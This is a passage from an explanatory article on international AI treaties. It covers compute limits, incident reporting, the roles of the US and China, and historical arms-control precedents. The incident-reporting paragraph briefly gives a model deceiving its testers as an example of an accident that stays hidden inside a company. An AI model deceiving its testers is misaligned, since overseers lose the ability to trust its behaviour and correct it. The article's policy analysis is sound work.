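This would take a lot of work, much of which would need new hardware or software. Governments would also have to let foreign inspectors near some of their most valuable technology. Shavit's method is designed to reveal as little as possible about the models, but an intelligence agency may still not accept the risk.

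A limit on computing power would also miss some dangers. Developers keep finding ways to train capable models with fewer calculations, so negotiators would have to lower the limit regularly. Once a company publishes a model for anyone to download, inspectors can't find every copy.

Incident reporting needs less intrusive checks, because the victims of an attack can report it even if the developer doesn't. If Hugging Face reported a break-in and OpenAI did not, a shared register would show OpenAI's omission. Governments would still have to rely on inspections or whistleblowers to learn of accidents that stayed inside a company, such as a model deceiving its testers.

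### Must the United States and China join?

The United States and China together have about 90% of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers. A treaty without them could not limit how their companies train models, so people who mainly fear a loss of control over AI tend to think both countries must join. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that they have reason to, because no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. But this argument can only persuade a government that believes the danger is real. Trump told the General Assembly that AI would be bigger than the industrial revolution and that he would not stifle it.

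The other countries could still agree on what companies may sell to them. The EU does this already, and companies would find it even harder to give up sales in the 20 countries behind the Call for Control if those countries required the same tests. This would protect their hospitals and banks from some bad products, but not from an attack by a model developed and run elsewhere.

A country that agreed to limit its AI could come under pressure to withdraw if a hostile neighbour had not accepted the same limits. The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines has had this problem. Most countries joined it after 1997, and trade in the mines almost stopped, even though the United States, Russia and China stayed out. But Finland left in January 2026 because it feared Russia.

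### Can narrow agreements come first?

Supporters of this approach can cite nuclear arms control as a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. That August, after years of failing to agree on a complete test ban, they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. A much broader treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons followed in 1968. The new channel between Washington and Beijing could be a similar first step.

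However, a narrow subject does not guarantee an agreement. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014, and in November 2026 Hickok and colleagues still described the talks as working towards a binding instrument. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on a few things AI must never do. With less than a month left, they have not done so.

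A narrow agreement can also reduce interest in a broad one. The 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests, and both superpowers tested more after signing it than before. Because there was less fallout, the public had less reason to complain. An agreement on AI incidents could have the same effect if governments treated prompt reporting as proof that the technology was under control.

### Does a voluntary body help or delay a treaty?

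Non-binding agreements have only sometimes led to treaties. In 1963, the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration on the use of outer space, and much of it was included in a binding treaty four years later. At the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, governments that could not agree on a forest treaty adopted voluntary principles instead. More than 30 years later, there is still no global treaty on forests.

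The space declaration had the support of both superpowers, which were already close to agreement. The commission has neither government as a member, so it is poorly placed to repeat this. But it could do some of the preparation for negotiations, for example by getting developers and its eight governments to try the common incident report suggested earlier. Negotiators would then know which questions companies could answer within a few days and which they would resist answering.

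The opposite worry is that companies will cite their work with the commission to argue against a proposed law. The claim that the commission is delaying a treaty now is much less plausible. The US government openly rejects global governance and doesn't need the commission as an excuse. Anthropic, which has a seat on the commission, has asked the Security Council for more than the commission has ever proposed.
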